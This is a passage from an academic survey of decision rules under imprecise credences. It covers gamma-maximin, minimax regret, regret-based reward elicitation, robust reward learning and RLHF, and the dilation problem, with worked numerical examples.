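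Without lotteries, both rules choose an option that is not best under any member of the set. If the agent can use lotteries, Gamma-maximin selects the earlier lottery, with an 80% chance of option 3 and a 20% chance of option 2. Minimax regret selects nearly the same lottery, with a 76% chance of option 3 and a 24% chance of option 2. That lottery's regret is about 0.46 at both ends of the range. Both lotteries are E-admissible, as is any lottery over options 2 and 3.

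*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same reason to randomise when researchers do not know whether a treatment helps or harms. Suppose its effect could be anything from −1 to 3. Treating everyone risks a regret of 1, and treating nobody risks a regret of 3, but treating each person with probability 0.75 limits expected regret to 0.75.

A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the agent takes. Suppose the menu gains a seventh option worth 6 under A and −4 under B. Its expected value is 3.00 at a credence of 0.70 and −1.20 at 0.28, and its largest regret is 4.08. But adding it raises the largest regret of option 5 to 0.65, while that of option 3 stays at 0.60, so the agent now takes option 3. Gamma-maximin gives each option a score that does not depend on the rest of the menu, so an agent using it still takes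 option 5.

### What the rules need from the numbers

The next table shows which option each rule picks when one view's values change. The reward set contains only A and B, without weights, and the agent cannot use lotteries.

| Rule | Original values | 1 added to every value under B | Every value under A multiplied by 10 | What A and B must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin, credence 0.28 to 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 6 | zero and unit |
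| Minimax regret, credence 0.28 to 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 6 | unit |
| Maximin, reward set | 5 | 3 | 4 | zero and unit |
| Minimax regret, reward set | 5 | 5 | 1 | unit |

Adding a constant to every value under B raises every option equally, so it does not affect regret. It does affect maximin, as it affected Levi's security test. This favours minimax regret when the uncertainty is about values, because moral theories and learned reward functions often have no fixed zero, so maximin could depend on a number that no feedback determines.

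Changing the unit of one reward function can change which option either rule selects. With the reward set, multiplying A's values by 10 moves the two rules in opposite directions. The worst value of almost every option now comes from B, so maximin selects option 4, which B ranks second. The largest regrets now mostly come from A, so minimax regret selects option 1, which A ranks second. An agent can cancel the multiplication by dividing each regret by the gap between the best and worst values under the same reward function. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that Fluri and colleagues use this normalised regret in their work on learned rewards. This normalisation resembles Lockhart's proposal for moral theories and has the same weakness, since adding one terrible option changes the unit.

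*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also objects that a comparison with the best case does not distinguish good performance from harmful performance. Subtracting 10 from every value under B would leave all the regrets unchanged, but option 5 would then be worth −7.65 if B is correct. This is not a problem if the agent must take one of the six options. It is a problem if someone uses a small regret as evidence that a system is safe to deploy and the menu leaves out the option of not deploying it.

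### Regret as a game against an adversary

The statistician Leonard Savage first suggested minimax regret, though he did not endorse it. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes it as a common rule for uncertainty without probabilities, and says researchers had only recently applied it to unknown utility functions. Regan and Boutilier (2012) extended this use to agents that make many choices in sequence in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their paper first appeared in 2009, before their work on nondominated policies.

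People find it hard to write down a reward function. They must turn their preferences into exact numbers for every action in every state, without confusing a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states. Regan and Boutilier therefore ask how little of the reward function a system needs to know to act well.

The reward function must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These can come from limits an expert states in advance, answers to questions or observed behaviour. Together they enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. If r lists the rewards and f lists the discounted frequencies with which a policy collects them, the policy's value is r·f.

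The agent picks a policy f, and an imaginary adversary then picks a reward function r from the polytope and a rival policy g so as to make the regret as large as possible. The agent's best policy solves

min over f, max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)

If the solution has value δ, no policy can outperform the agent's by more than δ in expectation, whichever reward function in the polytope is correct.

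For any policy f, the largest regret occurs at a corner of the polytope. Maximin and minimax regret therefore give the same answer for a set that contains only A and B as for the set of all their mixtures, so the dispute about including weighted mixtures, which was important for E-admissibility, does not affect these rules.

A polytope can have too many corners to check, so Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation. The computer keeps a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy, and finds the agent's policy with the lowest maximum regret over that list. It then searches the whole polytope for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is no higher than the policy's maximum regret over the list, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the computer adds the new pair to the list and repeats both steps.

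The running example needs only two threats if the polytope consists of the mixtures that put a weight of 0.28 to 0.70 on A. Suppose the list begins with the mixture at 0.70 and its best option, option 1. The agent's best reply is then also option 1, which has no regret at that mixture. The search finds that option 1 has a regret of 1.76 at a weight of 0.28, where option 2 is best, and adds this threat. The best reply to both threats is a lottery that gives option 3 a 76% chance and option 2 a 24% chance. This lottery's regret is at most 0.46 for every mixture in the polytope, so the process ends.

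In real problems, searching for the worst threat is the slow part, because it uses a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. Regan and Boutilier also tested a faster approximation that lets these variables take fractional values. On randomly generated problems, its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

### Asking only the questions that matter

The agent can also use the worst threat to decide what to find out. Regan and Boutilier's system asks bound queries, such as whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least b. It sets b to the midpoint of the reward's remaining interval, so either answer halves that interval. The system could always query the reward with the widest interval, but Regan and Boutilier prefer a strategy that also considers how often the agent's current policy or the adversary's policy takes the action, since a reward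 that neither policy collects cannot affect the regret.

They compared both strategies on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards per problem. A simulated user answered queries from a hidden true reward function. After each answer, the system computed a new policy using either minimax regret or maximin. With minimax regret and the preferred query strategy, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 queries on average, or under two per unknown reward. Its policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 queries, but it needed the remaining queries to prove optimality.

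This combination even achieved better worst-case values than the maximin systems, except at the very start, because its questions were more useful. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Always halving the widest interval reduced the total length to 15.6% of the original but lowered the regret more slowly.

A second test problem was to divide three units of computing resources between two servers with changing demand. It had 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action combinations. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries. The system asked about 12% of the combinations, while the maximin version with the same query strategy asked about 68%.

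Unlike real people, the simulated users always answered correctly, and some questions about values may have no answer. But the results show that an agent can remain very uncertain about a reward function and still choose well. Doubt that no evidence can remove is a practical problem only if the minimax regret stays high after the agent has asked every question that can be answered.

### How uninformative the feedback is

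Lazzati and Metelli turn this idea into a general measure. Suppose someone has a feasible set of reward functions and wants to use the unknown true one for some purpose, such as planning in a new environment or predicting which of two behaviours a person would prefer. Each purpose has a loss, which measures how bad a choice would be if a given reward function were correct. Their robust rule is to make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. For planning, the loss is regret, so the robust rule is minimax regret.

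They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that purpose. In the earlier example of an observer learning someone's weight on A, all the feedback together left the weight between 0.50 and 0.667. Option 3 is best throughout that range, so the uninformativeness for choosing among the six options is zero, even though the exact weight remains unknown. For the range from 0.28 to 0.70, the uninformativeness is 0.46 if lotteries are available.

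This is less strict than asking, as Skalse and Abate do, whether every function in the feasible set leads to the same choice. Suppose one reward function gives three actions values of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The best action differs between the two functions, but always taking the first action has a regret of at most 0.1. Mixing the first two actions equally would raise the largest regret to 0.5, although Lazzati and Metelli suggest it would be better. The best lottery takes the first action about 91% of the time and has a largest regret of about 0.09.

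They also developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint, so its error is at most half the distance between the two. In a small simulation, a person called Alice valued a ball, a square and a triangle on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left from six pieces of feedback, which included demonstrations and comparisons.

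The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported 0.20 and guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have produced an error of up to 1.64. The guarantee is valid but weak, since the feedback was not even enough to determine which policy Alice preferred.

If the loss is too large, one can collect more feedback or make a stronger assumption about how the feedback arises. For example, assuming that a demonstrator is perfect leaves a smaller feasible set than assuming that they are nearly perfect. Lazzati and Metelli warn that a stronger assumption lowers the measured loss but increases the unmeasured error if the assumption is false. When no feedback can reduce the doubt, only a stronger assumption can lower the measured loss, so low uninformativeness may simply reflect what the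 researcher assumed.

### A robust reward that fits none of the feedback

Sometimes the goal is to produce a reward function for a planner to use later. Lazzati and Metelli found that the robust choice can then lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the set contains two reward functions, which give three actions the following values.

| Reward function | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
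| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A planner given the first reward function takes action 1, which has a regret of 1 if the second is correct. The same is true with the functions swapped. The robust choice is a reward function that makes action 3 the only best action, because this limits the regret to 0.5. Neither function in the set does this, and neither does any weighted mixture of them. Similarly, no mixture of A and B makes option 5 best in the running example.

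The robust reward function lies outside the feasible set, which is surprising because reward learning normally searches inside it. This makes sense if the reward function is used as a tool for getting a planner to act well rather than as an estimate of what someone values. Reading the robust function as a moral view would be a mistake, since the feedback has already ruled it out.

How much a robust choice improves on an arbitrary member of the set depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice at best halves the worst error that an arbitrary member could cause. In planning, it can eliminate regret entirely. An arbitrary member could be a constant reward function, which would let the planner do anything. Planning with a reward function that makes only the demonstrated policy optimal produces no regret under any member of the set, as long as the environment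 stays the same.

### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over the feasible set of rewards instead. They argue that worst-case rules can be too conservative and hard to compute. They also point out that the feasible set is usually unbounded, because multiplying a reward function by a large number does not change which behaviour is optimal. Every policy would then have infinite worst-case regret in a new environment, so a worst-case rule has to limit the set, and it is unclear what bias the limit introduces.

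Minimizing the average regret over many reward functions gives the same policy as planning with their average, called the centroid. This still requires choosing how to weight the functions, and a common choice is to treat all functions with rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this apparently neutral prior can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has observed the demonstrator.

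The running example has the same problem. If every weight on A from 0 to 1 is equally likely, option 2 has a 40% chance of being best, option 3 has 27%, option 6 has 25% and option 1 has 8%. An agent could treat the weights as equally likely or the four options as equally likely to be best, but not both. Lazzati and Metelli choose neutrality between policies. They limit the values and advantages that a reward function produces, instead of the rewards themselves. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour.

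For a demonstrator who acts optimally, their centroid gives a reward of 1 to each demonstrated action and 0 to every other action in the states that the demonstrator visited. They tested it on a 100-square grid where the movement actions had the opposite effect in the new environment. The resulting policies largely tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions. These simulations illustrate how the method behaves but don't show that it serves the demonstrator's true goals better than a worst-case rule would.

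Lazzati and Metelli treat their prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that the true reward function comes from it. But a planner that uses the centroid acts exactly like an agent with that prior.

### Robust regret in language-model training

Developers who train language models from human feedback usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is only an approximation, so if training goes too far, its scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. One remedy is to consider a set of plausible reward functions around the learned one.

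*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to the set of all distributions over reward functions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned reward model. This distance measures how far rewards must shift, on average, to turn one distribution into another. A policy's expected value depends only on the average reward under each distribution, so using this set is equivalent to letting an adversary raise or lower the learned scores of the possible responses to each prompt by a total of at most δ.

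The adversary does best by using the whole budget to raise the score of one response that already scores well but that the language model rarely gives. The model can limit its regret by giving some probability to the highest-scoring alternatives. Suppose three responses have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget δ is 0.5. If the model always gives the first response, its largest possible regret is 0.3, because the adversary can raise the second response's score to 1.3. Under minimax regret, the model gives the first response with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, which lowers the largest possible regret to 0.21.

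A rule that maximises the worst-case value instead faces an adversary who lowers the score of the most common response, so it splits the probability equally between the first two responses. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the responses correctly, minimax regret does at least as well as this rule by the true values. If the learned scores equal the true values, minimax regret averages 0.94 in this example and the worst-case rule averages 0.90.

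In practice, the algorithm cannot list all possible responses, so it samples a group of them and adds a bonus to their scores. It also increases δ as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable there. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters and evaluated it with a larger reward model that they did not use in training. The table shows each method's greatest improvement in the larger model's score, and the improvement in the training score at the same point.

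| Method | Greatest improvement according to the judge | Improvement in the training score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, a standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

These averages over five runs support the view that guarding against the worst value is too cautious. They are weaker evidence for minimax regret itself, because the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did worse than the standard methods. The gain therefore also depends on the details of the full version. The judge was another reward model, so the experiment does not show that people would prefer the responses.

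The set in this method represents error in the reward model, which more or better data could reduce. Wang and colleagues recognise that users may value the same response differently, but average their rewards before considering the worst case, so lasting disagreement about values does not enlarge the set. If 60% of users held view A and 40% held view B, the target would be a single average reward, with weight 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B.

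### Penalising uncertain rewards

A simpler form of caution is to lower a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Developers often train several reward models and score each response by the models' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all three rules from one formula.

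They start with a probability distribution over the reward for each response. An adversary can replace it with a less favourable distribution but pays a penalty that grows with the difference between the two. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The response's worst-case score, including the penalty, is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward and E is the average over the original distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β). A very large β makes changes too expensive for the adversary, and the score becomes the mean. As β approaches zero, the score becomes the lowest reward that the distribution allows.

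The formula connects expected value with the worst case. Suppose an agent gives A and B credences of 0.5 each and applies the formula to the six options. With a large β, the agent picks option 3, which has a mean of 2.50. When β falls below about 0.78, the agent picks option 5, which has a lower mean of 2.35 but no uncertainty.

The variance version is safe only when the distribution is roughly normal or β is large. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. At a β of 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the variance version 0.24. At a β of 0.2, the exact formula gives −0.68, but the variance version gives −1.18, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small groups of reward models, which contain too little information for finer corrections. Even the variance, when estimated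 from five models, has a typical error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues did not train any language models, so their contribution is to clarify what existing methods assume. They also derive a formula that treats a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal, which raises the score of uncertain responses. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ + σ²/(2β). Caution therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, not from the mathematics alone.

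The distribution in Hahami and colleagues' paper represents the reward model's uncertainty, which better training could reduce. Applied to disagreement between people, the same formula would lower the score of every response they disagree about, however much some of them value it. The formula also needs a probability for each possible reward, which an agent with an unweighted reward set does not have.

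### When one member dictates the choice

A common objection to worst-case rules is that a single extreme member of the set can determine the choice. In the running example, option 3 has a higher expected value than option 5 whenever the credence in A is above 0.35, which covers five-sixths of the range. Option 3 leads by 0.35 at the upper end, while option 5 leads by only 0.07 at the lower end. Yet gamma-maximin and minimax regret both rank option 5 above option 3, because option 3's expected value is lowest and each option's regret is largest at the lower end.

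The problem is worse for reward sets. Suppose the set contains A, B and a third view under which option 4 is worth 100 and all the others are worth nothing. Maximin and minimax regret both pick option 4, which is second worst under A. The agent may find the third view barely credible, but a set without weights can't represent that.

One reply is that such a view should not be in the set. This is reasonable, but the decision then depends on where the agent draws the set's boundary. A view just inside it can determine the choice, while one just outside has no influence. Weighting the views avoids this sharp cutoff. Regan and Boutilier mention a percentile rule by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor that is somewhat less pessimistic than maximin, but it requires a probability distribution over the rewards, and avoiding such a distribution was part of the reason for using a set.

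Minimax regret also offers a partial answer. A member under which every option is equally terrible has no influence, because no choice would have avoided the loss. Under maximin, the same member could make all the options look equally bad and hide how they differ under the other members. Regan and Boutilier's experiments show that the extreme member can also indicate which question to ask next, though this is useful only if the question has an answer.

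Defenders of worst-case rules can also say that the rules are meant to protect against extreme possibilities. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of rational agents from AI safety research, applies this idea to models of the world. Its agents use ordinary probabilities where they have grounds for them, and prepare for the worst where they don't. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on a choice between two slot machines. In risky worlds, the machine that normally paid more sometimes caused a loss of 1,000.

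| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most of the damage that a badly mistaken prior caused, but in mostly safe worlds it led to about 100 times as much regret as a correct prior. The experimenters could calculate the difference because they knew how many worlds were risky. An agent uncertain between moral views can't make that calculation, and if evidence cannot separate the views, it will never learn whether its caution was worthwhile.

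## How dilation makes an answer widen uncertainty

Evidence that is equally likely under two value hypotheses leaves the ratio of the agent's credences in them unchanged. Other evidence can widen a range of credences, and sometimes it does so whatever the agent finds out. This is dilation. Suppose an agent is about to learn which of several possible findings is true. The findings dilate a claim if, after every one of them, the range of credences in the claim contains the old range and extends beyond it at both ends:

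lower P(claim | finding) < lower P(claim) ≤ upper P(claim) < upper P(claim | finding)

Some authors require the range to extend at only one end. A single prior cannot dilate, because conditionalising replaces one number with another.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that free evidence is always worth having. Levi and Seidenfeld then raised the problem of dilation with him, and he published a reply in 1974. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

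### Two tosses and a painted coin

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give a simple case that they trace to Walley. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the agent knows nothing about how the tosses are related. Let x be the probability that both land heads. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2, since it cannot exceed the probability that either toss lands heads. Then

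P(second heads | first heads) = x / ½ = 2x

P(second heads | first tails) = (½ − x) / ½ = 1 − 2x

As x runs from 0 to 1/2, both expressions take every value between 0 and 1. The second toss always matches the first at x = 1/2 and never does at x = 0. Before the first toss, the agent's credence that the second will land heads is exactly 1/2. Afterwards it ranges from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss landed.

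In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against credal sets. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a claim X, so their credence in it, r, runs from 0 to 1. White knows whether X is true. He takes a fair coin and paints over its markings. Of the two statements "X" and "not X", he writes the true one on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

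"X" faces up if X is true and the coin landed heads, with probability r/2, or if X is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − r)/2. These sum to 1/2, so the credence in heads, given that "X" is facing up, is r. If "not X" is facing up, it is 1 − r. Either way, the credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

White's objection relies on the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. The argument runs as follows:

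1. The agent knows the coin is fair, so their credence in heads before looking should be exactly 1/2.
2. The agent also knows that, after looking, their credence in heads will run from 0 to 1, whichever side is facing up.
3. By the Reflection principle, present credences should match the credences one expects to have after learning more.
4. The agent's credence in heads should therefore already run from 0 to 1, which contradicts the first premise.

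White concludes that the mistake is letting the credence in X be a range. With a credence of exactly 1/2 in X, the agent would keep a credence of 1/2 in heads. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe the problem as a conflict between deferring to known chances and deferring to one's known future credences (Reflection). Philosophers widely accept both principles, but few would follow Reflection here, because that would mean ignoring the evidence that the coin is fair.

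### An adviser of unknown reliability

The same thing can happen when an agent asks someone a question about values. Let V be a value claim, such as the claim that view A is correct, and suppose the agent's credence in V is exactly 0.5. An adviser will say "yes" or "no" when asked whether V is true. The adviser answers correctly with probability q, whether V is true or false, and the agent can say only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.9. A value below 0.5 would mean that something, perhaps the adviser's upbringing, leads them to the wrong answer more often than the right one. By Bayes' rule,

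P(V | "yes") = 0.5q / [0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)] = q

and P(V | "no") = 1 − q. A "yes" therefore moves the agent's credence in V from 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.9, and a "no" moves it to the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Both ranges contain 0.5 and extend beyond it on either side, so the question dilates V.

Now suppose the agent is sure that q is between 0.6 and 0.9. A "yes" gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 and a "no" gives 0.1 to 0.4. The agent's credence is less exact than before, but neither range contains 0.5, so this is not dilation. Each answer moves every probability in the credal set in the same direction, though by different amounts.

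A theorem stated by Wasserman and Seidenfeld explains the difference. If a credal set is convex and includes its boundary, a finding with two possible values can dilate a claim only if the set contains a distribution under which the finding and the claim are independent. Here, that distribution has q = 0.5, which makes the adviser's answer as uninformative as a coin toss. The range from 0.2 to 0.9 includes this value, but the range from 0.6 to 0.9 excludes it and so rules out dilation.

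A credal set must contain such a distribution for dilation to occur, but containing one is not sufficient. Suppose the set consists of two opinions about view A and all their mixtures. The credence in A is 0.28 in the first opinion and 0.70 in the second. The two opinions also differ about how often the adviser is right.

| Adviser's reliability under the first and second opinions | Range for A after "yes" | Range for A after "no" |
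|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.32 to 0.66 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.04 to 0.95 | 0.21 to 0.78 |

Both sets contain a mixture that makes the answer independent of A, but only the second set dilates. In the first set, a "yes" narrows the original range of 0.28 to 0.70. This fits Wasserman and Seidenfeld's analysis, in which sets of this kind dilate when uncertainty about how the finding bears on the claim is large relative to uncertainty about the claim itself.

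Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, proposed a condition that they believed was necessary and sufficient in general. Roughly, every member that puts the claim's new credence near the bottom of its range must treat the finding as evidence against the claim, and every member that puts it near the top must treat the finding as evidence in favour. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. In their counterexample, a claim starts with a range of 0.25–0.625. One finding changes the range to 0.06–0.92 and the other changes it to 0.27–0.83. The condition holds, but the second finding raises the lower end, so there is no dilation. For findings with only two possible values, Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given a necessary and sufficient condition.

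### Sets that dilate and sets that do not

Statisticians often build a credal set by starting with one distribution and adding others near it. Whether the set dilates depends on what counts as near. For example, the starting distribution might give equal probability to the four combinations of V being true or false and the adviser saying "yes" or "no".

A contamination set contains every distribution that puts most of its weight on the starting distribution and the rest on any distribution at all. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the credence in V runs from 0.40 to 0.60 before the answer and from 0.33 to 0.67 after either answer. A density-ratio set instead limits how much more likely one possibility can be than another. If no combination can be more than twice as likely as any other, the credence in V runs from 0.33 to 0.67 both before and after the answer.

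Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved a general version of this contrast. Density-ratio sets are the only ones that never dilate among sets that are built around the uniform distribution on an interval and meet a symmetry condition. Contamination sets around any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly along a line dilate some claim, however small the contamination. They conclude that dilation depends on a set's shape rather than its size. But the density-ratio set in the example avoids dilation only because its uncertainty about V was already as great beforehand as the contamination set's became afterwards.

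An agent who can toss coins loses even this immunity. Suppose the agent's credence in view A ranges from 0.28 to 0.70, and a fair coin unrelated to A is tossed. The claim that A is correct if and only if the coin lands heads has probability 1/2 under every member of the set, because the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true exactly when A is correct, so the credence in it widens to 0.28 to 0.70. If the coin lands tails, it widens to 0.30 to 0.72. A range that does not include 0.5 needs a second, biased coin, but Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that a suitable combination always exists. Anyone who accepts fair coins and wants to rule out dilation completely must therefore give every claim an exact probability.

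This does not show that dilation often affects the claims an agent cares about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld knew of real cases, including an expert system whose designers recommended not gathering the information that caused the dilation. They had no measure of how common such cases are, and advised statisticians neither to worry nor to dismiss the problem.

### Paying not to hear the answer

Dilation can give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose adviser has a reliability between 0.2 and 0.9, can choose an option worth 1 if V is true and 0 if it is false, or take a sure 0.45. Before hearing from the adviser, the agent values the uncertain option at exactly 0.5 and prefers it. Its lower expectation falls to 0.2 after a "yes" and to 0.1 after a "no". An agent who uses gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their lower expectations, will therefore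 take the sure 0.45 after either answer. Foreseeing this, the agent would give up as much as 0.05 in value to avoid hearing the adviser.

The same problem arises with the six options in the running example. If V is the claim that A is correct, option 3 is best before the answer, with an expected value of 2.50. After either answer, gamma-maximin selects option 5, worth 2.35, so the agent would give up as much as 0.15 in value to avoid hearing the answer.

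Good's theorem shows that an agent with a single prior never does worse in expectation by looking at free evidence before choosing, and so should never pay to avoid it. The agent could ignore the evidence and choose what they would have chosen anyway, which has the same expected value as choosing now. If some finding would make another option better, the agent can switch and gain. The theorem assumes that the agent will conditionalise on the evidence and then maximise expected value.

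The theorem holds for each member of the credal set. The table shows the choice between the uncertain option and the sure 0.45 for three members. Under all three, the uncertain option is worth 0.5 before the answer.

| Adviser's reliability | Choice after "yes" | Choice after "no" | Expected value of hearing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | sure 0.45 | option worth 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | option worth 0.5 | option worth 0.5 | 0.500 |
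| 0.9 | option worth 0.9 | sure 0.45 | 0.675 |

An agent using any single distribution in the credal set would not pay to avoid the answer, but a gamma-maximin agent would. After a "yes", the gamma-maximin agent evaluates the option using the distribution under which the adviser is usually wrong, and after a "no", the one under which the adviser is usually right. No single distribution in the set is that pessimistic after both answers. Good's proof requires the agent to use the same distribution to evaluate the evidence in advance and to choose afterwards, but a gamma-maximin agent switches between distributions.

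If the adviser's reliability q is between 0.6 and 0.9, this conflict does not arise. The agent takes the uncertain option after a "yes" and the sure 0.45 after a "no". This plan is worth 0.5q + 0.225, which is at least 0.525, so the agent would give up as much as 0.025 to hear the answer.

E-admissibility gives a different result for the less reliable adviser. After a "yes", the uncertain option is best if q is above 0.45 and the sure amount is best if q is below 0.45, so both are permissible. The same is true after a "no". The agent may keep to the uncertain option whatever the adviser says, and then hearing the answer does no harm. But the agent may also take the sure 0.45 each time, and an agent who expects to do so has the same reason to pay not to hear the answer as one who uses gamma-maximin.

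Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. They prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it. By that standard, E-admissibility does better than gamma-maximin in this example. But its advantage is limited, because it gives the agent no reason to keep to the option that makes listening harmless.

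### Three replies to the Reflection argument

One reply is that White's second premise wrongly equates a belief with its range of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joyce, among others, as arguing that the credal sets after the two outcomes differ even though their ranges for heads are the same. Every member is certain that "X" is facing up after one outcome and that "not X" is facing up after the other, so the agent doesn't know before looking which credal set they will have. Each member also satisfies Reflection on its own. A member with a credence of 0.9 in X expects to have a credence of 0.9 in heads if "X" is facing up and 0.1 otherwise, and these average to 0.5.

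If a credal set is like a committee, its members all start at 1/2 for heads and move apart after seeing the coin. None of them has reasoned badly, so one would expect dilation in an agent who is divided in the same way.

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey rejects Joyce's defence, arguing that Joyce's account, combined with Reflection, can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Topey concludes that defenders of credal sets must either find a compelling reason to give up Reflection or accept exact credences in White's case. Van Fraassen's principle concerns single credences, so much depends on how Reflection applies to sets. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proves that credal sets which update in the usual way defer to their better-informed successors in one sense, called S-Trust, so it is hard to claim that dilation violates every reasonable form of deference.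 But the result doesn't help an agent who uses gamma-maximin, because that rule ranks options only by their lower expectations, which are low after both answers.

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most striking examples of dilation rest on a confusion about independence. In a version of White's case, someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and the agent learns only whether they landed the same way. This can be evidence about the fair coin, even though it seems not to be. If the second coin has a 90% chance of heads, learning that the coins match makes it 90% likely that the fair coin landed heads. The two tosses are independent under every member of the set, but the fair toss and the report of a match are not. If they were, there would be no dilation.

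With a single prior, two events are independent exactly when learning about one leaves the credence in the other unchanged. With a credal set, learning about one event can leave the credence in the other unchanged without the two being independent. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a thick coin that lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. When it lands on its edge, someone announces a colour, chosen for unknown reasons. The agent's credence that black will be announced for the second toss ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, both before and after learning the colour announced for the first. But the announcements need not be independent, because whoever chooses the colours could be linking them.

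This diagnosis explains why dilation seems mysterious, but Pedersen and Wheeler's remedy is less convincing. They construct a set in which the agent's credence that the fair coin landed heads stays at 1/2 after the report of a match. They note that someone who then tosses another fair coin to guess the result will break even on average, whatever the bias of the coin that matched the first. But a random guess also breaks even when two tosses have an unknown connection, and they accept that dilation is reasonable there. Breaking even therefore doesn't show that the credence should stay at 1/2.

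Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum give the third reply, that White's case is odd even for people whose credences are all exact. The agent learns a biconditional, a claim that one thing is true if and only if another is, and people have poor intuitions about such evidence. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.9 in X would also have to raise their credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9 on seeing "X" facing up, which feels wrong for a coin known to be fair.

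The adviser example shows the limits of this reply. A "yes" from the adviser also amounts to a biconditional, since it tells the agent that V is true if and only if the adviser is right. But nobody finds it odd that a "yes" from an adviser who is right 90% of the time should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.9. The reasoning is familiar, yet dilation still occurs because the agent does not know whether to trust the adviser.

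### Changing the theory to avoid dilation

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding the problem either by changing how credal sets update or by restricting which sets are reasonable. The philosopher Henry Kyburg took the first approach. His theory always uses the most precise estimate available, so the agent with the fair coin would keep the credence of 1/2, but this conflicts with conditionalising. The result about fair coins is a problem for the second approach, which would have to exclude every set that gives any claim a range of credences.

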